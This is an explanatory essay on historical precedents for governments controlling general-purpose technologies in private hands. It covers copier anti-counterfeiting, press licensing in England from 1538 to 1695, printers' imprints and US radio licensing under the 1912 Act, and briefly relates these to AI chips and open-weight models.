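# Precedents for governments controlling general-purpose technologies in private hands

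## What it means to control a general-purpose technology

A general-purpose technology is a tool with many uses, most of them harmless, such as a printing press, radio, printer or computer. (Economists use the term more narrowly.) Governments have often wanted to stop one harmful use of such a tool without taking the tool away, and efforts against counterfeiting illustrate two ways to do this. One is to punish the act without restricting people who own copiers. Under the U.S. Code (2023), section *Obligations or securities of United States*, anyone who counterfeits US currency "with intent to defraud" faces a fine, up to 20 years in prison, or both. The other is to make copiers that can't reproduce banknotes. This constrains every owner, including a teacher who wants a giant $20 bill for the classroom wall, but the police don't have to find anyone because the copy is never made.

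In *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior*, the law professor Cheng (2006) distinguishes "fiat", which prohibits conduct and punishes violations, from "structure", which makes the conduct harder or less profitable. Cheng imagines a post office that collects letters in open wicker baskets, from which nosy neighbours steal. A legislature could use fiat, raising the penalty for stealing mail and stationing officers beside a few of the baskets, or it could use structure and require locked steel boxes, which would lead most people to stop trying.

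### Why governments turn from the act to the tool

A prohibition deters people only if they expect the police to catch them. Cheng cites behavioural research in which a 50 percent chance of punishment had some deterrent effect and a 10 percent chance had almost none. Longer sentences did not make up for the lower chance. Prohibition therefore suits crimes with few offenders who leave evidence.

Counterfeiting used to take skill and equipment, which made forgers easier to catch. The National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993) reported that lithographic presses still accounted for 90 percent of counterfeit US notes. A forger using a press had to print a great many notes to recover the cost, and a large run usually gave the Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, enough evidence to find the source. But colour copiers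 and printers were getting cheaper. The average electrophotographic colour copier, the common type, cost $36,000 in 1987. By 1993 one was on sale for $13,500, and the council's committee expected ink-jet printers to cost $1,000 or less by 1995. In the nine months to June 1993 the Secret Service recorded 205 ink-jet cases, scattered across the country and apparently unrelated. In 23 of the 115 cases that involved $20 notes, the forger had passed a single note.

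Digital methods produced less than 1 percent of the counterfeits detected in the United States in 1995 and 54 percent in 2005, according to the National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006). The typical new forger was about 18, worked alone and printed a few notes at a time as needed. The council warned that such notes might be almost impossible to track. Forensic methods developed for printing presses did not help much either. The Secret Service kept a library of counterfeits sorted by their printing mistakes, but a colour copy of a real $20 bill has no such mistakes, as the agency explained in Route Fifty's *Secret Service stays on the trail of funny money* (2006). Investigators also had no good way to tell one brand of ink-jet printer from another.

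The makers of the machines were far fewer than the people who might misuse them. The 1993 committee counted 21 companies that made colour copiers and printers, and it projected 4.9 million colour printers attached to American personal computers by 1995. Cheng argues that corporations are easier to regulate than individuals because they are few, have known addresses and have commercial reasons to obey, while individuals are dispersed and hard to follow. Cheng's main example is income tax. Americans comply at much higher rates on wages, where the employer withholds the tax, than on income that nobody else withholds or reports. Central banks took a similar approach when they developed a system that stops computers from reproducing protected notes, described in the Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004).

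Cheng lists several limits to regulating through structure. Some conduct involves no company that a government could regulate. Determined offenders will get around almost any obstacle, so Cheng wants ordinary prohibitions kept in reserve for them. Taking away the opportunity to offend may also weaken people's sense that they ought to restrain themselves, and Cheng treats this as an open empirical question. Liberty is another concern, because people often don't know that a rule built into a design is governing them. In *The Law of the Horse*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig accepts that a government will choose among its tools partly by how well they work, but adds that the choice also raises a question about values.

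### Four places where a rule can take hold

A control point is the place where a rule takes hold, and for the technologies considered here there are four.

| Control point | Example |
|---|---|
| The person | A state lets only licensed operators transmit by radio. |
| The device | A regulator bars shops from selling a radio until its design passes official tests. |
| What the device produces | A printer adds a hidden identifying mark to every page. |
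| The information the device runs on | A court orders a website not to publish the design file for a printable gun. |

Governments can combine these kinds of control. The English system that lapsed in 1695 licensed printers and presses and also required official approval of each text, according to CECC's *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, a page from a US government commission. The categories can also overlap. A copier's block on copying banknotes is a control on the device, although it works by examining each job.

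The points of control differ in how many targets a government has to reach and how easily those targets multiply. Building a device takes a factory, while copying information takes seconds, so a rule on information may work only if it is enforced everywhere at once.

### Permission, refusal and marking

A licence is official permission that someone must obtain before owning, using, exporting or publishing something. Under equipment approval, a manufacturer may sell a device only after an authorised body certifies that its design meets official standards. For example, the *Approval Guide* of the FCC, the US communications regulator, states that a company must obtain authorisation before marketing or importing a radio device, and marketing includes advertising as well as selling. The buyer does not have to apply for anything and may never learn that the requirement exists.

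Requiring a licence to publish is a prior restraint, meaning that the government can stop a publication before it appears instead of punishing the publisher afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, and the government carries a heavy burden to justify one. In the Pentagon Papers case, which the First Amendment Encyclopedia describes, the US government went to court in 1971 to stop newspapers from printing secret documents about the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that they could publish. The ruling did not give publishers general immunity, so a government that cannot block an article in advance may still be able to prosecute over its contents.

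Built-in refusal means that hardware or software detects a forbidden job and does not carry it out. *Regulation by Software*, a 2005 law-journal note, describes four features of rules enforced this way. They are rigid, and they can be opaque, so that a user sees a job fail without knowing why. Users cannot ignore them the way a driver can ignore a speed limit. They can also fail suddenly, for example when somebody publishes a workaround that any owner can install.

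A tracing mark is a sign on a device's output that identifies the device, its maker or the time of production. By itself, it does not prevent misuse. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2010) compares a camera at a traffic light, which makes the police more likely to catch an offender, with a speed bump, which makes the offence itself difficult. A tracing mark is like the camera, and built-in refusal is like the speed bump. Cheng makes the same distinction but warns that the two are ends of a continuum, and notes that measures like the camera tend to raise more worries about civil liberties. Such measures also need police, prosecutors and a law against the underlying act.

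Both controls are built into a machine that somebody else owns, and the owner can open it up. Legislators sometimes respond with an anti-circumvention rule, which makes it an offence to disable or bypass the control. Such a rule can apply to people who never intended the harm the control was meant to prevent, such as repairers or hobbyists.

Function creep is the use of a control, or of the data it generates, for purposes beyond the one that justified it. Suppose a government requires printing machines to leave tracing marks so that it can catch forgers, and the police later use the same marks to identify the author of an anonymous leaflet.

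### How a small error rate blocks mostly lawful jobs

Any detector wrongly blocks some lawful uses (false positives) and lets through some forbidden ones (false negatives). When forbidden uses are rare, even a very accurate detector can block far more lawful uses than forbidden ones.

In a hypothetical city, people send a million jobs to their printers, and 100 of those jobs are forgeries. Every printer has a detector that catches 99 percent of forgeries and wrongly stops 1 percent of lawful jobs.

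| | Jobs | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgeries | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Lawful jobs | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 | 989,902 |

The printers block 10,098 jobs, of which only 99 are forgeries. About 99 percent of the blocked jobs are therefore lawful, even though the detector correctly classifies 99 percent of forgeries and 99 percent of lawful jobs.

More generally, let *p* be the share of all jobs that are forbidden, *d* the share of forbidden jobs that the detector catches, and *f* the share of lawful jobs that it wrongly blocks. The share of blocked jobs that are forbidden is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, *f* has to be about as small for even half of the blocked jobs to be forbidden. To reach half in this city, the detector would have to cut its false positives from one lawful job in 100 to one in 10,000.

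Evasion makes the ratio worse. If 80 of the 100 forgers switch to old printers with no detector, the new printers catch about 20 forgeries and still block 9,999 lawful jobs. A more lenient detector would block fewer lawful jobs but would usually let more forgeries through.

Whether such a detector is worth having depends on how much harm each mistake does, as well as on the error rates. An ordinary user in this city loses one print job in 100, and nearly all the forgeries stop if the forgers don't go elsewhere. A holiday photograph that fails to print wastes a minute of someone's time, but a political poster that fails to print the night before an election is a more serious loss.

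### AI chips, model weights and downloaded models

An AI chip is a specialised processor that companies use in large numbers to train and run AI models. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers originally designed for computer graphics and which perform many calculations in parallel. Google developed its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit.

Most AI models today learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts an enormous list of numbers to improve the model's performance. The file of numbers that results is called the model weights, and anyone with that file, standard software and enough chips can run the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished file costs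 almost nothing.

Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. Open source is a stricter label that normally also covers the code, the training data and the freedom to use them for any purpose, though people still disagree about its exact requirements.

Somebody who uses a model on a company's servers never holds the weights. The user sends a request to a data centre, where the company runs the model on its chips and sends back an answer. The company can therefore screen the request, keep a record, refuse to answer or close the account, and when it finds a flaw it can repair the model for every user at once.

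People can run a downloaded model on their own computers, without the developer seeing their requests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists what sets these models apart: wider access, easier customisation, the ability to run them locally, and the developer's inability to withdraw access or monitor use. The safeguards come with the model, but users can remove them, for instance by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Bengio and colleagues explain that a hosting site can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still use it or post it elsewhere.

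The same properties make open-weight models useful. A hospital could keep patients' records on its own machines. Developers can adapt a model to a minority language that the original company ignored, and outside researchers can look for faults. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers both the danger that releasing some models' weights might enable serious misuse and the danger that keeping other models closed might concentrate a great deal of power.

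The control points for generative AI are the model's weights (information), the chips (devices), and the text or images the model generates (output). When a model runs on a company's servers, an identifiable firm stands between the user and the output. There may be no such firm when the model is downloaded, although the largest models still need a lot of hardware to run.

### The questions to ask of each control

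Five questions apply to every case, from the printing press to AI models: what harm the government feared, who was responsible for preventing it, how people evaded the rule, what evidence exists that the rule had an effect, and what lawful activity the rule hindered.

The feared harm can be indirect. Counterfeiters passed about $61 million in fake US notes in 2005, which the National Research Council estimated was less than 0.01 percent of the value of the currency in circulation. The Council was more worried about public confidence in the currency. When counterfeit Canadian $100 notes reached 300 per million, as many as 11 percent of merchants stopped accepting genuine ones.

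The duty often falls on somebody other than the wrongdoer. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asks when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the misconduct, such as a client's accountant or an employer who hires unauthorised workers. For machines, these could include the manufacturer, the software company, the shop and the website that hosts a file. Without liability, they may have little reason to act. For example, Cheng observes that a shop display that encourages impulse buying also encourages theft, and the public pays for the police and the courts.

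People may evade a control by disabling it, keeping an older machine, buying abroad or using a different tool. How much skill evasion takes matters as much as whether it is possible. Cutting open a steel mailbox with a torch gives a thief access to only that mailbox, but a programmer who defeats a software check can share the method with everyone.

Evidence of whether controls work is hard to collect, partly because nobody files a report when a would-be forger gives up. Partial counts can also mislead. Digitally produced notes rose to more than half of the counterfeits found in the United States, while the total value of counterfeits passed there stayed at roughly $40 million to $50 million a year. Counting only the digital notes would have suggested that counterfeiting was growing, when much of the change was forgers switching methods.

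The loss of lawful activity is even harder to count, because only blocked print jobs are visible. A person who knows that a printer marks its pages may decide not to print a leaflet, and that decision does not appear in any statistics. Owners who do not know the control exists have no reason to complain about it.

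## Licensing the printing press in England, 1538–1695

Between 1538 and 1695, English law usually required printers to get official approval before printing a text. The Crown feared heresy and rebellion, and over time it tried to prevent them by regulating all four control points: who could print, how many presses they could own, what had to appear on the page and which texts they could publish. It left much of the enforcement to a London trade guild, the Stationers' Company, whose members had commercial reasons to hunt for illegal presses. The system collapsed in 1641, lapsed between 1679 and 1685, and ended in 1695.

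### The 1538 proclamation

Henry VIII began to control printing during his break with the Pope. In June 1530 he banned the printing of new English books about scripture until a bishop had approved them. A proclamation of November 1538 extended the rule to every book in English, which the Privy Council, the king's closest advisers, now had to examine. It also banned the import of English books. The legal historian Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Henrician Proclamation 1538*, treats the proclamation as the precedent for licensing all books before publication.

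The Privy Council had too much other business to enforce the rule consistently, and the historian D. M. Loades, whom Deazley quotes, found that people kept producing and importing illicit books. The government was not yet mainly targeting print. Between February 1535 and July 1540, it brought 347 treason charges over spoken words and only ten over written ones.

### How a guild came to police printing

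London's bookbinders, booksellers, illuminators and writers of legal texts formed a guild in 1403. In 1557 the Catholic queen Mary I gave this guild, the Stationers' Company, a charter that allowed only its members and people with a royal grant to print in England. This privilege was unusual because London custom generally let a member of one guild practise another's trade (Deazley 2008, *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*).

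A member who wanted to publish a book got permission from the Company's wardens and entered the title in its register. Entry gave the member the sole right to print the book, an early form of copyright that belonged to publishers rather than authors. The official licence came separately, from a bishop, minister or other authority who approved the contents, and a book could be entered in the register without one.

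Historians disagree about whether Mary meant to create a censor. The charter's preamble contains a complaint about seditious and heretical books, which the historian Harry Ransom accepted as her real motive. But Mary had to issue another proclamation against such books only a year later, and in 1559 her Protestant successor, Elizabeth I, confirmed the charter in almost identical terms, including its commitment to Catholic doctrine. Cyndia Clegg, a historian of Elizabethan censorship, therefore doubts that censorship was the charter's main purpose. Deazley likewise concludes that Tudor censorship remained improvised, and that monarchs relied more on treason laws and proclamations than on the guild.

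The bargain became explicit in the 1580s. Elizabeth had given about ten stationers the sole right to print the most profitable books, including Bibles, law books and almanacs, and the other printers were complaining of poverty. John Wolfe, their unofficial leader, said that anyone could print any lawful book, whatever the queen ordered. The authorities imprisoned him in 1582. The following year he admitted his error and in return got membership of the Company and a share in one of the monopolies he had attacked.

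In May 1586 the privileged stationers petitioned the Privy Council to keep their monopolies. They argued that nobody would pay for a first edition if rivals could copy it cheaply, and that treason and heresy would spread unless the government let only known men print. In *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586*, Deazley (2008) sees the stationers as using the queen's fears to protect their business.

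Seven weeks later the Star Chamber, a court of royal councillors and senior judges, gave them most of what they wanted. Every owner of a press had to register it with the Company. Nobody could set up a press outside London, Oxford or Cambridge, or start a new one in London until the number of printers had fallen. The Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London would examine books before publication. Company wardens could seize illegal presses and have them sawn to pieces or smashed at a blacksmith's forge.

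Kraakman's gatekeepers often need the threat of liability before they will act, but the stationers gained from enforcement because every unlicensed press they destroyed had belonged to a competitor. The arrangement cost the Crown little and used people who knew the trade. But it gave the Company a reason to look for pirated schoolbooks before seditious pamphlets. It also let established printers help write the rules for newcomers, and critics see the same danger in proposals to license AI developers.

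A second Star Chamber decree tightened the system in 1637. The decree, which Rushworth reprinted in *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*, named the twenty master printers who could operate in London. Each had to promise, with guarantors, to pay £300 if he printed anything unlicensed. Printers needed a new licence even to reprint a licensed book, and had to put their own names and the author's on everything they printed.

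Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, and the licensing system collapsed with it. In June 1643 Parliament, by then at war with the king, ordered the return of licensing and registration. The poet John Milton replied in 1644 with *Areopagitica*, an unlicensed pamphlet. He argued that readers should judge books for themselves, that licensers would suppress useful works, and that controlling books alone could not make people virtuous. He proposed that books carry the name of the printer and preferably the author, so that the law could punish harmful ones after publication. However, Milton opposed toleration of Catholic publications and later worked as a licenser.

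### What the 1662 Act required

The monarchy returned in 1660, and the laws that Parliament had made without a king became void. Charles II blamed the recent rebellion partly on an uncontrolled press, and in 1662 Parliament revived most of the 1637 decree as a statute. The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* divided the work of approving books by subject:

| Subject of the book | Who could license it |
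|---|---|
| Common law | The Lord Chancellor or the most senior judges |
| English history and affairs of state | The Secretaries of State |
| Heraldry | The Earl Marshal, who oversaw coats of arms |
| Everything else, including religion, medicine and philosophy | The Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London |

These officials could appoint deputies, and the heads of Oxford and Cambridge universities licensed most books printed there. The licenser kept a manuscript copy so a printer could not alter the text after approval. The printed book had to open with the licence and the licenser's name.

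Other sections limited the number of printers, type founders and presses. The number of master printers would fall to twenty as existing ones died or left, not counting the king's and the universities' printers. Only four master founders could cast type. The archbishop and the bishop chose the master printers and founders. A master printer could keep two presses, or three if he had held high office in the Company, and had to give the same £300 security as in 1637.

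Anyone who set up a press or let a room to a printer had to notify the Company first, as did carpenters who built presses, smiths who forged iron parts for them and founders who cast type. The penalty for failing to do so was £5, half of which went to whoever sued for it. Because unemployed printers were turning to secret, illegal work, the Act also forced masters to hire them, even when a master had nothing for them to do.

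Under Section XIV, a royal messenger with a warrant from the king or a Secretary of State could search any house or shop on "some probable reason" to suspect illegal printing. So could the master or a warden of the Company, with a constable. Searchers could come at any time they thought fit, demand to see the licence for any book in production, seize unlicensed sheets and take the offenders to a magistrate, who had to jail them until trial. They took any unlicensed book they thought hostile to the Church or the government to the archbishop, the bishop or a Secretary of State. The homes of peers and of people outside the book trade were exempt unless the king or a Secretary of State issued a special warrant.

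A first offence barred a printer from his trade for three years, and a second barred him for life. Judges could also impose fines, prison or corporal punishment, but not death or maiming.

### Roger L'Estrange and John Twyn

Roger L'Estrange, a royalist pamphleteer, thought the guild could not be trusted. In *Considerations and Proposals in Order to the Regulation of the Press* (1663), he pointed out that the authorities had fined no booksellers and prosecuted only one since the king's return, despite many seditious books. The guild was also divided, as its printers wanted fewer printers and its booksellers wanted more, because competition made printing cheaper. Each side accused the other of spreading libels. In 1663 the printers asked the king for a company of their own. In *Liberating the Press*, a thesis on the end of licensing, Kazan (2023) reads their petition as a veiled threat that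 without a monopoly, printers would have to print treason to make a living.

The government appointed L'Estrange Surveyor of the Press in August 1663. The Act did not create this office, which combined licensing with detective work. L'Estrange approved books that fell outside the other licensers' categories, and paid close attention to informants in the trade, who helped find secret presses. Contemporaries called him the Bloodhound of the Press. He held the post until 1688. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*, finds that the Company lost much of its role in policing content to him and the royal messengers.

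L'Estrange's best-known case came within weeks. Before dawn one morning in October 1663, he went with a constable to the house of John Twyn, a London printer, and knocked for about half an hour before Twyn let them in. Twyn had been printing *A Treatise of the Execution of Justice*, which argued that the people could lawfully put a king to death, and he had tried to break up the type while they waited. He said he had not read the text closely, admitted only that it had seemed "mettlesome stuff", and would not name the author.

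The Crown charged Twyn with treason because the Licensing Act did not allow the death penalty. An Old Bailey jury convicted him in February 1664, and he was hanged, drawn and quartered. Press controls helped officials find the printer, but the threat that frightened the rest of the trade came from the older law against treason itself.

### How many books had a licence

Most printers ignored the licensing rule for most books. The table combines estimates by the book historians Clegg, W. W. Greg and D. F. McKenzie, as Deazley and Kazan report them.

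| Period | Historian | What the historian counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1560s | Clegg | Register entries that record Church approval | 3% |
| 1570s | Clegg | Register entries that record Church approval | 7% |
| 1580s | Clegg | Register entries that record Church approval | 42% |
| 1576–1640 | Greg | London books that appear in the register | 60–70% |
| 1668 | McKenzie | Printed items that carry a licence | 11% |

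The figures measure different things, so they do not form a single trend. Clegg's percentages leave out books that nobody entered in the register. Some books have disappeared, and *An analysis of the Stationers' Company Register, lost books and printing* compares register entries with surviving copies to identify them. Still, the rise in the 1580s suggests that the 1586 decree had an effect, since only 13 percent of entries recorded official approval as late as 1585.

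McKenzie's count is the most direct test of compliance with the 1662 Act. He examined 458 of the 491 items then known from 1668 and found a licence in 52. The Company's register for that year also listed only 52 licensed books, so printers had not just left the licence off the page. Even in royalist Oxford, fewer than half the items had one.

The licensers could not have kept up if every work had been submitted to them. They were unpaid, and many did not read each manuscript to the end. Edmund Bohun, a licenser in the 1690s, complained of having to read for six or eight hours a day. Topical pamphlets had to appear quickly, so their authors often skipped the licence even when the content was harmless. Kazan, following the historian Michael Treadwell, concludes that the government never meant to license everything. It used the missing licence as an easy charge against books it disliked for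 other reasons. Since almost every printer had broken the law, officials had wide discretion over whom to prosecute.

The limits on presses worked better. Nobody set up a press outside London, York, Oxford and Cambridge until the Act expired in 1695. A printing press was heavy and noisy, and building one took a carpenter, a smith and a type founder, while a manuscript could pass from hand to hand unseen. But the limits also prevented harmless printing, so a Bristol merchant who wanted handbills had to order them from another town.

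The lapse of 1679 to 1685 gives some idea of what the Act added. Parliament let the Act expire during a political crisis over whether James, the king's Catholic brother, should inherit the throne. James's opponents relied on the press and did not want to renew the controls. Pamphlets multiplied, and by March 1681 there were 23 periodicals. L'Estrange started his own newspaper, *The Observator*, to answer them.

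By August 1684 only four periodicals remained, although the Act was still not in force. Charles II had defeated the opposition press with proclamations, prosecutions and propaganda. The collapse after 1681 shows that a determined king could silence newspapers without a licensing statute. It is hard to say how much of the earlier surge came from the lapse, because the crisis would probably have increased printing even under the Act. James, who became king in 1685, had Parliament revive the Act that year and used it to favour Catholic books and suppress Protestant criticism. Searches also continued. The bookseller Francis Smith claimed to have been a prisoner forty times in 24 years.

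### Why the Act ended in 1695

James fled in 1688, and the Act outlasted him by only a few years. Licensers embarrassed both parties. One Whig licenser lost the post for approving a book that offended the Tories, and in 1693 Parliament had the licenser Bohun dismissed for approving a pamphlet claiming that William and Mary ruled by conquest. That year the Commons voted 99 to 80 to extend a group of expiring laws that included the Licensing Act.

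In 1695 the Commons dropped the Act from a similar bill, and the Lords put it back. On 17 April the Commons adopted eighteen reasons for refusing to restore it, and the Lords gave way the next day. The first reason was that the Act had failed. It was supposed to prevent seditious printing but set no specific penalty for it, leaving offenders to the ordinary courts, which could try them without the Act. Yet it imposed heavy penalties for matters that concerned neither Church nor state.

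Many of the other reasons were about trade. The Company controlled the printing of most classical authors, so scholars had to pay high prices for bad editions and could not import better ones. Licensers could charge whatever they liked, because the Act set no fee. A customs officer could not open a package of books unless a stationer and a scholar were present, but he had to open it to find out that it contained books. Some people faced penalties for things they could not know. For example, a smith who made an iron part for a press without telling the Company owed £5, even if he did not know what the part was for.

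The Commons also objected that the Act allowed searches of private houses by day or night, and that it banned "offensive" books without defining the word. They suggested that if James II had stayed on the throne, a licenser could have used the word against books critical of Catholicism.

Many of these points came from the philosopher John Locke, whose friend Edward Clarke, an MP, presented the reasons to the House. Locke had devoted more than half of a memorandum written a few months earlier to the Company's monopoly. He thought it absurd for anyone to claim ownership of works by authors who had lived before printing, and suggested limiting rights in a new book to 50 or 70 years. Free Speech History's *1695* notes that he also attacked searches on mere suspicion. To illustrate the law's vagueness, he asked whether a licenser might one day find it heretical to say that the Earth moves. Locke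 argued that people should be free to print whatever they could lawfully say, and answer for it afterwards if they broke the law.

The nineteenth-century historian Thomas Macaulay observed that the Commons ended licensing over matters of detail, without addressing whether a free press was good in principle. Kazan thinks this understates the importance of the trade complaints, because limits on printers and imports were part of how the Act restricted ideas. The arguments were already decades old by 1695. Kazan thinks the difference was that MPs had grown hostile to royal monopolies and that the new institutions of public credit depended on reliable news. A law of 1694 also required an election at least every three years, and MPs may have worried about facing one under a licenser from the other party.

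The government had another reason to worry less about losing the Act: it could still punish printers severely after publication. In 1693 it tried William Anderton for treason for printing pamphlets in support of the exiled James, and executed him. He was the first person since Twyn to face that charge over printed matter.

### What followed

Printing spread quickly after the Act expired in May 1695. A printer was at work in Bristol that month, and others opened in Shrewsbury in 1696 and Exeter in 1698. Kazan reports that London went from 50 presses in 1695 to 150 in 1705. The official *London Gazette* had been the only newspaper, but by the end of 1695 it had three rivals, and by 1704 newspapers were selling 44,000 copies a week. About two dozen provincial papers existed by the mid-1720s. Writers published attacks on Church doctrine, and Catholics could print prayer books without a censor.

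The stationers lost their monopoly and asked Parliament for new protection. They eventually got the Statute of Anne in 1710, the first copyright statute, which protected the right to copy a book without requiring anyone to approve its contents.

After licensing ended in 1695, printers no longer needed permission to publish, but they could still be prosecuted and had to guess what a prosecutor would tolerate. Seditious libel was the crime of publishing matter that brought the government into contempt, and truth was no defence. The writer Daniel Defoe stood in the pillory for it in 1703, after publishing a satire on High Church hostility to Protestant dissenters. The minister Robert Harley then hired him to write in support of the government. The Crown could also charge printers with treason, and in 1719 it hanged John Matthews, an eighteen-year-old printer, for a pamphlet that supported James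 II's son.

### The printer's name, from 1799 to digital campaigning

Parliament again regulated the presses themselves a century later, during the war with revolutionary France. The Unlawful Societies Act 1799, which aimed mainly to suppress radical clubs, required anyone with a printing press or type to register it with a local official. Type founders and press makers had to record their customers. Printers had to put their name and address on each paper and keep a copy for six months, marked with the name of the customer who had ordered it. Omitting the printer's name could bring a fine of £20 per copy.

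The rule was meant to let officials trace a pamphlet to its printer, much as Milton had suggested in 1644. It was not a prior restraint, because nobody had to approve the text. Unlike the hidden marks that some colour laser printers now add, the printer's name was visible, and a printer who wanted to stay anonymous could omit it or invent one. The rule therefore constrained honest printers most. It also discouraged them from taking lawful but unpopular work, since the authorities would know who had printed it.

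Parliament abolished the registration of presses in 1869 but kept a duty to name the printer, which it later narrowed. From 1883, the law also required election posters to carry the names and addresses of their printer and publisher. Later laws added the promoter, the person who causes the material to be published.

The Elections Act 2022 extended these imprints to digital material from November 2023. Paid online political advertisements must give the name and address of the promoter and of anyone the promoter is acting for. The duty also covers some unpaid posts by parties, candidates and registered campaigners. Digital imprints do not name a printer. If an imprint will not fit in a post, the promoter can put it somewhere readers can reach directly, such as a linked page.

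## Licensing radio operators and stations

A radio transmitter is easier to find than a secret printing press, because it works only by sending out a signal that strangers can receive. Officials in seventeenth-century London relied on informants to find secret presses. A transmitter's signal can also interfere with other people's reception, which gave governments a reason to license radio that was unrelated to heresy or rebellion. Licensing worked fairly well until millions of people owned transmitters.

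### Interference and direction finding

A transmitter sends out waves of a particular length, and a receiver selects a station by tuning to its wavelength. If two stations use the same wavelength at once, the receiver picks up both, and the stronger can drown out the weaker. Early transmitters made the problem worse because they used an electric spark, which spread energy across many wavelengths, so one crude set could disturb stations tuned to different ones. According to White's *Pioneering Amateurs (1900-1917)*, an employee of the American Marconi company compared amateurs who used untuned spark sets to careless children banging tin pans.

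Finding a transmitter takes an antenna that is sensitive to direction. *The FCC's Radio Intelligence Division* (Radio News, 1944) describes the simplest kind, a loop of wire that turns on a vertical axis. The signal fades out when the loop is broadside to the arriving wave, so the operator turns the loop until the sound disappears and reads the direction, or bearing, from a scale. Each bearing gives a line on the map, and the transmitter should be where the lines from two different places cross.

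Even the best equipment of the 1940s seldom measured a bearing to better than one degree. That error shifts the line by about 17 miles at a distance of 1,000 miles, but by only 92 feet at one mile. Searchers therefore began with distant stations, which could identify the city, and then sent cars to find the street. They wanted at least four bearings for the long-range stage, because three inaccurate lines can meet at a single point by chance.

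### The Radio Act of 1912

Until late 1912 any American could transmit without permission. Many amateurs were teenagers who built their sets from magazine instructions, and some enjoyed annoying the authorities. In 1907 officials found no legal way to stop an amateur who was deliberately interfering with the Washington Navy Yard. When the naval station in Boston complained about interference, one reply was "Who ever heard of the navy, anyway?" Newspapers reported in 1909 that amateurs had sent fake messages about shipwrecks. According to White, the Navy suffered from interference partly because its own equipment was primitive.

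The US was already moving towards radio licensing when the *Titanic* sank on 15 April 1912. The bill that became the Radio Act was in print in February, and on 3 April the Senate ratified an international radio agreement that called for governments to license ship stations, as White explains in *Early Government Regulation (1903-1941)*. *August 1912*, a US government summary by the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, states that the disaster prompted the Act, but these dates suggest it played a smaller role. The sinking made the bill more urgent, and two days afterwards the *New York Herald* reported that the president was moving to stop "mob rule" of wireless.

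The bill at first made no provision for amateur transmitters. Gernsback (1912), who sold radio kits and published magazines for hobbyists, suggested giving amateurs wavelengths of 200 metres and claimed to be the first to suggest this. *An Act to regulate radio communication* (U.S. Congress, 1912) set a similar rule, limiting private stations with no commercial business to 200 metres or less and to one kilowatt of power, or half a kilowatt near a naval or military station. The Secretary of Commerce and Labor could make exceptions.

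Both the station and the person operating it needed a licence. The Act set these penalties:

| Offence | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Transmitting without a station licence | Fine of up to $500, and possible loss of the apparatus |
| Operating without an operator's licence | Fine of up to $100, up to two months in prison, or both |
| Breaking a technical rule, such as the wavelength limit | $100 for the owner and $25 for the operator, with loss of the licence for repeated offences |
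| Deliberate interference | Fine of up to $500, up to a year in prison, or both |
| Sending a false distress call | Fine of up to $2,500, up to five years in prison, or both |

Unlike the English licensers, American officials did not approve messages in advance, but they did require stations to use a mark that could be used to trace them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Navigation enforced the Act. Radio inspectors gave each amateur station a call sign made up of a district number and two letters, according to the bureau's *Radio Stations of the United States* (1913). A listener who heard a call sign beginning with 1 knew that the station was in New England, and the inspector there could look up the owner. Using somebody else's call sign was an offence.

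The country had only 12 radio inspectors in 1915, according to Marine Review (1916), and although inspecting ships was their most important work, they also caught amateurs. The Bureau of Navigation's *Radio Service Bulletin* lists Los Angeles amateurs whom officials fined or suspended in 1915 and 1916, mostly for using wavelengths above 200 metres or having no licence. The Act exempted stations whose signals had no effect outside their own state. A. W. Eaton of Los Angeles argued in 1914 that his signals could not leave California, but the court fined him because he could interfere with licensed amateurs nearby who were listening to signals from other states.

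Officials also policed language. One amateur in Massachusetts lost his licence for three months for sending profane and abusive messages.

By the 1920s many amateurs believed that officials had limited them to wavelengths of 200 metres and below to kill off the hobby, because such short waves were thought to have little range. White doubts this, since Gernsback supported the limit and the Commerce Department promoted amateur radio. The belief about range was wrong. In the early 1920s amateurs sent signals across the Atlantic on wavelengths of about 200 metres and below, and commercial services soon wanted the short waves too.

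### The supposed collapse of amateur radio

Official reports do not support the claim, often made in histories of amateur radio, that the Radio Act of 1912 cut the number of American amateur stations from about 10,000 to about 1,200.

The smaller number appears to come from a count of licences. According to an account on the amateur-radio blog KB6NU (2012), the government issued 1,185 amateur station licences in the four months after the Act passed. But the Act took effect on 13 December 1912, exactly four months after the president signed it, so the count would end on the day stations first needed a licence.

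*Wireless Operators Rush to Get Licenses* (*Electrician and Mechanic*, January 1913) put the number of stations around New York alone at about 10,000, most of them amateur. Gernsback had claimed 400,000 amateurs nationwide the previous spring. These figures are guesses, and they probably include people who only listened and so needed no licence.

The Bureau of Navigation's *Annual Report of the Commissioner of Navigation* (1917) gives the licences issued in each year to 30 June:

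| Year | Station licences, all classes | Amateur operator licences |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 1,496 | 1,841 |
| 1914 | 2,309 | 1,172 |
| 1915 | 4,039 | 3,067 |
| 1916 | 5,601 | 4,199 |
| 1917 | 4,417 | 3,302 |

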